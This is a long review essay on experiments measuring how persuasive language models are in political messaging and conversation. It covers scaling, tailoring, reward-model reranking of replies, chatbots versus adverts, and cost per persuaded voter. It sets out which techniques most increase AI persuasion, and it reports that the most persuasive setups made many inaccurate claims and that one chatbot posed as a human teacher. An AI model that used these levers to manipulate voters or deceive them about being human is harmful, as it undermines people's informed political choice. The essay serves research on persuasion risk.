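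The researchers also considered whether the companies had trained GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to be less persuasive, which would have artificially flattened the top of the curve. They thought this was unlikely because such training would probably damage related skills like creative writing, and because both models complied with every request.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested training for persuasion with static texts. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained one copy further on persuasive arguments. Across 835 American participants in five groups, this copy changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the model trained only on conspiracy pages. If the groups were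 equal in size, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5.

That result supports the lower-bound argument, though the comparison was with a model trained on conspiracy pages rather than an ordinary one. In the same experiment, texts from GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text. The difference was −0.01 standard deviations, but the interval of about −0.2 to 0.2 is wide enough to include a modest effect. A larger experiment is needed to show whether a persuasion-trained model can exceed 12 points with a single message.

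### Three explanations for a flattening curve

The curve could flatten because the models have stopped improving at persuasion, because there is a limit to how persuasive 200 words can be, or because the audience won't change its views any further. All three could be true at once. The 24-model study can't distinguish between them because it used one format and no model trained to persuade. Researchers could test each explanation by changing one factor at a time.

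| Possible limit | What to change | What to expect if this is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The models | Train or prompt them for persuasion, with the same format and audience | Effects rise above the old ceiling |
| The single message | Allow longer texts or a conversation, with the same models and audience | Effects rise, and larger models may pull ahead again |
| The audience | Compare people and issues with more or less headroom, with the same models and format | Effects level off at different heights, and better models or longer formats add little |

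There is good evidence that the format limits persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, in the debater contest, the limits that eliminated the AI's lead cut its replies from about 294 words to 55 and its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups there, the number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the effect. A larger model may know more useful facts but can't fit many more of them into 200 words.

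The audience matters too, even though people had not reached the end of the scale. The researchers chose issues on which the average Democrat and the average Republican both held moderate views. For someone who starts at 50, a 12-point shift covers less than a quarter of the distance to full agreement. But people can stop moving long before they reach 100. The gain from a tenfold increase in model size averaged 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across issues. Messages about privatising veterans' healthcare had large effects that kept growing with model size, while messages about affirmative action had small effects that soon levelled off. The same models wrote both sets of messages in the same format, so the difference must lie in the issues or in how the audience felt about them.

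In the debater contest, the AI's lead over human persuaders also varied with people's starting attitudes. It was 8.7 points among people near the bottom quarter of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those near the top quarter. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. A test that recruits mostly sympathetic people will therefore tend to understate a stronger persuader's advantage.

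The most informative experiment would vary model size, persuasion training, format and initial attitude together, with enough participants to compare how persuasion changes with model size in each condition. If larger models were more persuasive only in conversation, the single-message format would be the main constraint. If persuasion levelled off at the same point for every combination of training and format among people with the same initial attitude, the audience would be the best explanation.

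### Does parameter count still describe progress?

In 2024, parameter count was already an imperfect measure of how advanced a model was. It is a worse measure now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports that size alone accounted for about 9% of the variation in task success across 19 open models. The training regime, including whether developers had trained a model for extended reasoning, accounted for 86%. That result concerns reasoning tasks, and persuasion may differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that post-training adds little on tests of knowledge but a lot on mathematics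 and following instructions. Persuasion requires both knowledge and following instructions, so it isn't obvious in advance how much post-training should help.

The conversation experiments suggest that post-training can make a model much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that appeared seven months apart and differed only in post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Based on how persuasiveness rose with model size in conversation, they predicted that a hundredfold increase in training computation would add only 3.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

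This was a surprise because Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found no significant difference in persuasiveness between four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with different general post-training. That result came from a 2,325-participant pilot for the 24-model study. Either the commercial developers used more effective post-training on GPT-4o, or post-training increases persuasiveness more in conversation than in a static message.

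A small model can also be made as persuasive as a larger one. Hackenburg and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generate at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and used a reward model to choose among them. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations produced no significant gain, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues found a gain from training on persuasive arguments. It is still unclear which training methods work best.

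Comparisons between generations of models have given mixed results. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families in the studies they pooled. But they had only three to five data points per family, and their interval runs from the GPT-3 family being 0.25 standard deviations less persuasive than the GPT-4 family to 0.12 more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that newer models beat campaign adverts that older models had only matched. Neither paper establishes how much more persuasive a model becomes with a given gain in general ability.

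### The case for a ceiling on persuasion

The best argument for a ceiling is that persuasion depends on the listener as well as the speaker. A model can keep getting better at mathematics because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on anyone's loyalties. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. Those theories may well be right, but we can't tell from them whether the limit is 12 points, 20 or 40.

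Estimates of the maximum persuasive effect have depended on what researchers tested. The 24-model study estimated it at about 12 points for static messages. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation in their conversations would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. A new technique could exceed these figures.

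Models' persuasiveness has not risen sharply as their general ability has improved. In the debater contest, Hackenburg and colleagues used models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the AI's average effect was 13.9 points, below the 15.9 they had estimated with models from 2025. The issues and participants differed, so this doesn't prove that progress has stalled, but it is hard to reconcile with very rapid growth.

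For static messages, the original forecast has held up reasonably well so far. The percentages that Hackenburg and colleagues report for the advantage of conversation imply that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7.2 points and one from GPT-4.5 by about 6.9, although OpenAI probably used more than five times as much computation to train GPT-4.5. The figures come from separate experiments with different issues, so comparing them is only a rough check. The comparison suggests that a single short message from a larger general-purpose model will be little more persuasive. That forecast would be much riskier for a model trained to persuade or one that can hold a conversation.

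## Personalised messages and conversation: two null results and a large retest

A campaign that can't get a larger model can try to make its current one more persuasive by giving it information about the people it is writing to, or by letting it talk with them. Two experiments with GPT-4 found no clear advantage in either. A later study, many times larger, tested both again, along with training, prompting and model size.

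### Messages tailored to the reader

Microtargeting means adapting a campaign message to the person who will receive it. The practice became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target adverts in the 2016 American presidential election. Tailoring can work better than sending everyone the same message only if different arguments work best on different people.

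Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 wrote more persuasive messages when given personal data. They recruited 8,587 American adults and asked each for ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. For 64% of them, a web application put between one and nine of these attributes into a prompt, and GPT-4 immediately wrote a message of around 200 words for that person. The researchers instructed it to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the reader without revealing that it had any information about them. Another 16% read a generic message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data. A further 10% read a message tailored to the wrong attributes, and the remaining 10% read no message.

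| Issue | Generic message | Tailored message | Wrongly tailored message | Tailored minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 | +1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 | −4.65 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 | −2.75 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.66 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | −1.37 |

*Effects in points, relative to people who read nothing.*

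On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.226). That P-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval for the effect of tailoring from about −3.6 to 0.8. The null result is fairly informative because the data are hard to reconcile with a benefit of more than about a point, though tailoring could have done considerable harm.

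Tailoring may have done worse than the overall P-value suggests. On China and NATO, it was significantly less persuasive than the generic message. The P-values for the separate issues imply standard errors of at most 1.4 points each, so pooling the four results should give a standard error of about 0.6, roughly half the one above. The interval would then run from about −2.6 to −0.2, and tailoring would count as less persuasive than the generic message across these four issues. The wider interval is still the better guide to other issues, because the effect of tailoring varied so much among these four.

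Messages that GPT-4 tailored to the wrong sort of person were only half as persuasive as the generic messages, a difference of about 3 points. Supplying the right attributes made the tailored messages 1.7 points more persuasive, a gain that was large on NATO but not significant on average (P = 0.152). These results suggest that the personal data helped a little, but that GPT-4 was bad at tailoring and would have done better to make the best general case.

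Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or its training may have led it to reduce each group to one stock opinion, so that a message meant for a Democrat, for example, came across as a stereotype.

They also tested whether more data helped. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points (P = 0.20), which implies an interval from about −0.07 to 0.33. Over the eight steps from one attribute to nine, that ranges from a loss of about half a point to a gain of 2.6, so they measured the value of extra data less precisely than the effect of tailoring as a whole. They learned very little about either from the renewable energy issue, because initial support was so high that no message had a detectable effect.

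Hackenburg and Margetts had tested one model and one way of prompting it, on a sample that leaned Democratic, and they suggested that their findings might be a lower bound. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating the null result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage for personalisation. They had also suggested that the advantage might be larger in conversation.

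### Short conversations with GPT-4

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested tailoring and conversation side by side. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial political topics. GPT-4 argued against whatever position each person started with. (People with neutral views could be pushed either way, except that a programming error in the first study gave all of them the case for more immigration.)

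| Treatment | What GPT-4 did | Did it know the person's background? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote one persuasive text | No |
| Tailored message | Wrote one text for this person | Yes |
| Direct conversation | Argued its case over six turns | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Asked questions over six turns to help people persuade themselves, without adding new arguments | Yes |

Two control groups read or chatted about board games. The researchers predicted that the treatments would rank in the order of the table, with the generic message weakest and motivational interviewing strongest. Nearly all the treatments changed attitudes, by around 2.5 to 4 points, but the first three did about equally well. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

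Argyle and colleagues say their design could detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 points. If so, the null result rules out much of the benefit that advocates of tailoring and conversation had hoped for. But each study had only about 310 people per treatment. Even with the two studies pooled, the usual formula supports the 1.5-point figure only if people's attitude changes had a standard deviation below 10 points. The standard errors in the large retest imply a standard deviation of about 16 points there, which would raise the minimum detectable difference here to about 2.5 points. The two teams measured attitudes differently, so the comparison is loose, but I would treat 1.5 points as an optimistic estimate.

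### The large retest

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the retest, *Levers of Political Persuasion*, between December 2024 and May 2025. Across three experiments, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. In each conversation, a participant discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could take up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, though they earned nothing extra for staying longer.

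The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal data, so they could estimate the effect of each.

| What changed | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
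| Reward model, open-weight Llama models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Imitation of successful conversations, Llama models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Information prompt instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

#### Conversation

With GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive than a static message. The 41% that the paper gives for GPT-4o doesn't quite fit the published effect of that model's static message, 6.1 points, which would make the advantage about 48%. (The 41% implies a static effect of 7.2 points, the figure used earlier to compare the two models. With 6.1, GPT-4o's short messages come out a little weaker than GPT-4.5's, not a little stronger.)

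When the researchers questioned people again a month later, the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared. The effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. The standard errors are still compatible with a difference of nearly 2 points in either direction. A campaign that contacted voters a month before an election might gain little by using conversations instead of short messages.

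#### Two ways to train a persuader

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training designed to make models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment to make similar replies more likely.

For the second method, a reward model, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's opinion would change. They then used it at every turn of a new conversation:

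1. The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies to what the person has just said.
2. The reward model predicts how persuasive each one will be.
3. The person sees only the reply with the highest score.
4. The person answers, and the process starts again with the longer conversation.

The persuading model doesn't change. A machine chooses among drafts during the conversation, much as an operator might do outside one.

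The reward model worked best on weak models. It raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 5.9 points to 9.0, which is evidently the source of the paper's headline figure of 51%. The largest Llama, at 405 billion parameters, rose from 7.6 to 9.8, a gain of 28%. Imitation added almost nothing, and its interval excludes a gain of more than 0.7 points, possibly because some conversations succeed when the person is easy to persuade, and a model can't learn much from copying those. The reward model learned from a much larger set of conversations, so it had a better chance of telling whether success came from good replies or a persuadable person.

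For commercial models, a larger test in the same paper overturned a null result. In the second experiment, the reward model changed their persuasive effect by −0.08 points (interval −1.05 to 0.88). In the third, it added 0.80 points (interval 0.33 to 1.26). The third experiment had over four times as many people in this comparison, used a partly different set of models and had the reward model choose from 20 replies instead of 12. The extra replies probably mattered least, because the earlier formula for choosing among drafts implies that picking from 20 gains only about 15% more than picking from 12. Sample size is a likelier explanation, since the second experiment's interval already included the third's estimate.

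Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models benefited less because their replies were more alike, which gave the reward model less variety to choose from. They also had the reward model choose only among replies written under the same instructions. A reward model that could choose between a factual reply and a personal story, for example, might do better, so their estimate may be a lower bound.

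#### Instructions and facts

Each model received one of eight instructions. The basic one simply told it to be as persuasive as it could.

| Instruction | Gain over the basic prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Give many facts and pieces of evidence (the information prompt) | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 0.92 to 1.81 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debate | +1.26 | about 0.8 to 1.7 |
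| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | about −0.4 to 0.5 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | about −0.5 to 0.4 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | about −1.2 to −0.3 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | about −2.0 to −1.1 |

The information prompt moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Models were less persuasive when they chose their own strategy than when they were told to use facts, so they did not reliably find the best approach themselves. In later tests against campaign adverts, however, the information prompt did not help every model.

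Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. These results make it plausible that facts account for much of the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, and an instruction can also change a reply's tone and structure. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight instructions its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

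#### Size

Larger models were more persuasive in conversation, as they had been with static messages in the 24-model study. Among open-weight models that the researchers had trained in the same way, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained in different ways, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This null result is very weak evidence against an effect of size, because the interval includes the 1.83-point gain. Differences in training between the companies could easily have hidden such a gain.

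### The most persuasive version and its errors

Gains from separate changes may not add up, so the researchers also estimated the effect of an operator combining the best choices. They trained a statistical model to predict the attitude change for each combination of AI model, post-training, instruction and personal data. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much those people's attitudes had changed. To avoid selecting conversations for lucky results, they made each prediction without using that conversation's outcome.

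The effect was the 15.9 points cited earlier, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points in the published version and 26.5 in the preprint. These figures suggest what a skilled operator could have achieved in early 2025 with the methods tested, but they come from a small share of the data.

The extra persuasion came with more false claims. The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 factual claims each, and fact-checking rated 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, with 16% rated inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, so the broad pattern is probably right even if many individual ratings are wrong.

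The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The estimated change was −0.73 points (P = 0.157), which implies an interval from about −1.7 to 0.3. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It's more likely that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a future model that has more facts to draw on, or checks its claims first, could be just as persuasive with fewer errors.

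### Why the conversation results differed

Hackenburg and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with that of Argyle and colleagues. Different models are unlikely to be the main reason, because Argyle's team used GPT-4 in May 2024 and Hackenburg's team found an advantage for conversation using a version of GPT-4o released that August.

Sample size may partly explain the different results. Argyle and colleagues' treatments moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points. If conversation adds 41% to 52% to the effect of a message, the expected gain in their experiments was between 1 and 2 points, close to the smallest difference they could detect even by their own estimate. Their topics may have made a gain even harder to detect. They chose two divisive issues and always argued against the person's existing view, while the later study covered hundreds of issues and included people who already agreed.

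The design probably mattered more. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the mental effort of engaging with an argument, which psychologists call elaboration, so they tried to keep the arguments the same in every treatment. To check, they had GPT-4o summarise each text in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped closely. But if conversation persuades mainly because the AI can present more evidence, keeping the content constant removes much of its advantage. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to write its single messages as an expert in persuasive writing, but in the direct conversations they told it to mimic how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. Those conversations lasted a few minutes at most.

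The two studies therefore tested different things. Argyle and colleagues tested whether interaction helps when the arguments stay much the same, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared nine minutes of conversation with 200 words of text and found the conversation more persuasive. They did not show that the interaction caused the difference, because a longer text with as many facts might have been just as persuasive. In an experiment on conspiracy beliefs by Costello and colleagues, a single tailored message did nearly as well as a conversation, which leaves that possibility open.

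The null result for conversation failed within a year as a forecast of what chatbots could do. Newer models have since changed people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talk with them about political causes. The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour, measured by actions such as signing a real petition.

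### How much personal data adds

The null result for personalisation held up much better. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. In the first experiment, they put the person's initial attitude and written reasons for it into the prompt. In the second, they also fine-tuned models on conversations that included nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the second and third, they gave the same data to the reward model so that it could choose replies for that person. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%.

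The retest strictly overturns the null, since its interval of 0.22 to 0.64 excludes zero. But the effect is small enough to treat as null for many practical purposes, and it would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point. A campaign with millions of conversations might choose a smaller margin, especially if it already has the data. Hackenburg and Margetts were right that their estimate might be a lower bound, but the later figure still lies inside the interval implied by their P-value.

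A smaller study could easily have missed the effect found in the retest. Seven of the 11 comparisons in the pooled figure were null on their own. Based on the pooled standard error, a single study would need more than 40,000 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points, and both earlier experiments were far smaller.

The retest may understate the value of personal data, because every conversation is personalised to some extent. People reveal their views as they talk, and the model can respond to them. The retest therefore compared a model given personal data at the start with one that could pick up information during the conversation. The gain from personal data might be larger for a static message, where the model has no other source of information about the reader, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no such gain.

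#### The debate experiment that favoured personalisation

The best-known contrary evidence is Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the work, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and significantly more persuasive than humans when it had a little personal information about the person it was debating.

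The debate result is good evidence that a personalised GPT-4 can beat an ordinary person, but weaker evidence that the personal information made the difference. Suppose that GPT-4 beats humans by 2 points without personal data and by 4 points with it, and that every comparison has a standard error of 1.5 points. Only the second lead is significant, but the 2-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4 is not. To measure the value of the data, researchers have to compare GPT-4 with and without it directly, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a much larger sample.

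Personal information may also help more in a formal debate than in a chat about policy, since choosing the right line of argument early could matter when time is short. That is speculative, and the retest found no sign of an effect large enough to turn parity into a clear lead.

#### Personality and richer data

Several studies have found that messages are more persuasive when AI tailors them to people's psychological traits. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues matched political messages to people's ideology. People rated matching messages as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation of liberalism. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon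 and colleagues found that political adverts tailored to personality were more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

The results differ partly because researchers measured different things. People may say that a message suits them without changing their minds about the policy. Hackenburg and Margetts found a hint of this. Participants were 4.3 points more likely to say a correctly tailored message would appeal to someone somewhat like them, but the tailored messages were not more persuasive. Donations are a harder test, so those results deserve more weight.

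The type of data may matter too. The large retest gave models people's attitudes, reasons, demographics and political views, but not their personality scores. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain background information might work better than the usual demographics. A chatbot that has talked with someone for months could know far more than a five-minute survey can collect, including which arguments have changed that person's mind before. The 0.43-point estimate is a good guide to what a campaign could gain from the kind of data already in a voter file, but it is a poor guide to what such a chatbot could do.

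Anyone who tests richer data will face the same precision problem. With 2,000 conversations split evenly, and attitudes that vary as much as they did in the retest, the minimum detectable effect would be about 2 points. A null result would rule out the more alarming claims about personalised persuasion, but the true gain could still be several times larger than Hackenburg and colleagues found.

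## Chatbots against campaign adverts: no difference in 2025, an advantage in 2026

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign adverts in two experiments and found neither clearly more persuasive. The comparison matters to campaigns deciding whether to spend money on chatbots or on the adverts they already buy.

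The first experiment, in December 2024, had 5,198 participants and covered one issue, whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which either said it was an AI or posed as a teacher called Nicole. A control group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.363 points and the teacher's video by 0.349. The P-value of 0.601 implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −0.04 to 0.07, so the chatbot's advantage was probably no more than a fifth of the video's effect. Five weeks later, both effects had shrunk by a little over 40% and were still almost equal. It made no difference whether Claude posed as a human.

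Three minutes is long for a political advert, so in March 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the effects on the share of people who agreed with the position, in percentage points.

| Position | Chatbot | Advert | Chatbot minus advert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
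| For lower tuition fees | 20.3 | 19.1 | +1.4 (−2.5 to 5.3) |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | +2.6 (−0.7 to 5.9) |
| For transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 | −3.6 (−6.7 to −0.5) |
| All three | | | −0.1 (−2.1 to 1.9) |

*The differences adjust for participants' characteristics, so they don't exactly match the other columns. Intervals derived from the published standard errors.*

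The overall null result is fairly precise, but it averages over issues with different results. It also depends on the measure, since the adverts were slightly but significantly more persuasive than the chatbots on the full five-point scale (P = 0.018).

### The cost of persuading one voter

These experiments made people watch the advert or open the chat. In a real campaign, as Chen and colleagues point out, persuasion has two steps. A voter must first receive the message and then accept it. A survey experiment measures only acceptance, so the researchers estimated the cost of getting people to receive the message as well:

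$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of exposing one person}}{\text{lasting effect per person exposed}}$$

The researchers assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points for both methods, based on the five-week follow-up. Campaign practitioners put the price of adverts at about $50 per thousand viewings, or 5 cents each. But people skip, ignore or half-watch adverts, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in a real YouTube campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which cut the effect to 0.05 percentage points. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter.

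For the chatbot, they paid to recruit people in three ways.

| How they found people to chat | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a panel of paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

These figures assume that the chatbot's effect in the real world would be 100% of its effect in the experiment. The published comparison of $48 to $74 with $100 therefore depends on discounting the advert's effect by 99% and the chatbot's by nothing. Other choices reverse it:

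| Share of the effect that survives | Advert | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for adverts, 100% for chatbots (published) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for adverts, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | about $340 to $530 |

A smaller discount may be appropriate for a chatbot, because people choose to talk with it and have to type replies. But the researchers' own trial supports applying some discount, because users typed nothing in 59% of the conversations when they were offered $1 on Meta, and people recruited through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. Their cost figures are best read as a demonstration of the method, since the ranking depends on a number that nobody has measured.

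The "persuaded voter" is also someone who changed their mind about a policy, which may not change their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* warns that effects on attitudes may not reliably predict effects on behaviour.

Chatbots were also harder to scale up. The paid Meta advert reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user typed at least two messages, a rate of 0.9%. Reaching everyone on Prolific in the United States, about 110,000 people, would persuade only 5,500 voters, even with no discount. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000 after the 99% discount.

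### The retest

In July 2026, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reported that the study had appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* and had found chatbots and traditional methods equally persuasive. Four months earlier, Chen, Kalla and Le, three of the six original researchers, had released a retest that reached a different conclusion. The retest, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people.

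The data were collected in August and November 2025. In August, 12,988 people took part, and the chatbots argued for lower tuition fees or against a $15 minimum wage.

| Position | Chatbot, March 2025 | Advert, March 2025 | Chatbots, August 2025 | Advert, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For lower tuition fees | 20.3 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 5.9 (borrowed) |

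On tuition fees, the chatbots beat the advert by 6.8 points. The standard errors imply a 95% interval no wider than about 4 to 10 points. Participants were randomly assigned and the groups were tested at the same time, so this is good evidence that these chatbots were more persuasive than this advert.

The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. The researchers moved the people who saw the blank page into the control group and used the advert's effect from March instead.

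Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 came next on tuition fees, and Grok 4 came last, though it beat the advert by 5 points. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 came just ahead of GPT-4.1. In November, the researchers tested newer models on 6,157 people and had the chatbot argue against whatever view each person held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with an average effect of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. Effects varied widely around these averages. Relative to the control group, Claude won over 31% of the opponents of lower tuition fees but only 7% of the supporters.

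The November experiment did not include an advert because, the researchers reasoned, older models had already beaten one in August. The claim that chatbots beat adverts therefore rests on one advert shown to people in August and one figure taken from elsewhere.

The retest didn't estimate costs either. On tuition fees, the chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the advert, which would cut their relative cost by a third. Using the median expert's discount instead of the lowest changes the cost of adverts by a factor of 14. The cost of exposure still matters more to a campaign's budget than the chatbots' new advantage.

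### Did better models cause the change?

The data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that recent gains in the general capability of language models made them substantially more persuasive. On tuition fees, the chatbots' effect was 20.3 points in both tests. Their advantage appeared because the advert's effect fell by 5.6 points, even though both tests used the same 43-second video. On the five-point scale, the chatbots' effect rose from 0.48 to 0.57 while the advert's fell from 0.51 to 0.42, so each accounted for about half the change in the gap between them.

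The fall in the advert's effect is larger than chance would usually produce, but chance could still explain part of it. The August participants also started with a more favourable view of lower tuition fees than earlier participants, which left fewer people to win over. If they were harder to persuade, chatbots that matched the old figure had improved. That is plausible, but the researchers would have needed to test the old chatbot on the new audience to confirm it.

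On the minimum wage, the researchers tried to correct for the change in audience by reweighting the March data so that people who resembled the August participants counted for more. This cut the advert's estimated effect from 9.7 points to 5.9. It also halved the standard error, from 1.6 to 0.8, which is surprising because reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. Without the reweighting, the chatbots still lead by 3.9 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 7.3, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on this step.

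But the paper reports no such correction for the old chatbot, which had talked with people from the same March sample. If reweighting shrank the old chatbot's effect in the same proportion as the advert's, it would fall from 12.5 points to about 7.6, and the new models' 13.6 would be an improvement of about 6 points. Without reweighting, the improvement is only 1.1 points. Reweighting the existing data would settle which figure is closer.

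The comparison between two Claude models is similarly uncertain. Sonnet 4's effect was 2.1 points larger than 3.7 Sonnet's on tuition fees and 3.4 points larger on the minimum wage. The combined gain is about 3 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 6. This gain might not come from the model, because the researchers also changed the prompt.

The March prompt, which drew on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, instructed Claude to listen, show compassion and vulnerability, and keep each reply to 60 words. The August prompts had no such limit, and the chatbot's median output rose from 281 to 614 words per conversation. The 60-word limit could have held back the old Claude, as similar limits held back the AI in the debater contest.

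The chatbot's extra time is a less likely explanation. People could chat for up to 500 seconds, more than ten times the length of the tuition advert, but the limit was the same in March, when the chatbot and the advert tied. The three-minute teacher's video was also no more persuasive than the 43-second advert on the same question, though different people watched them.

#### Grok 4 as a yardstick

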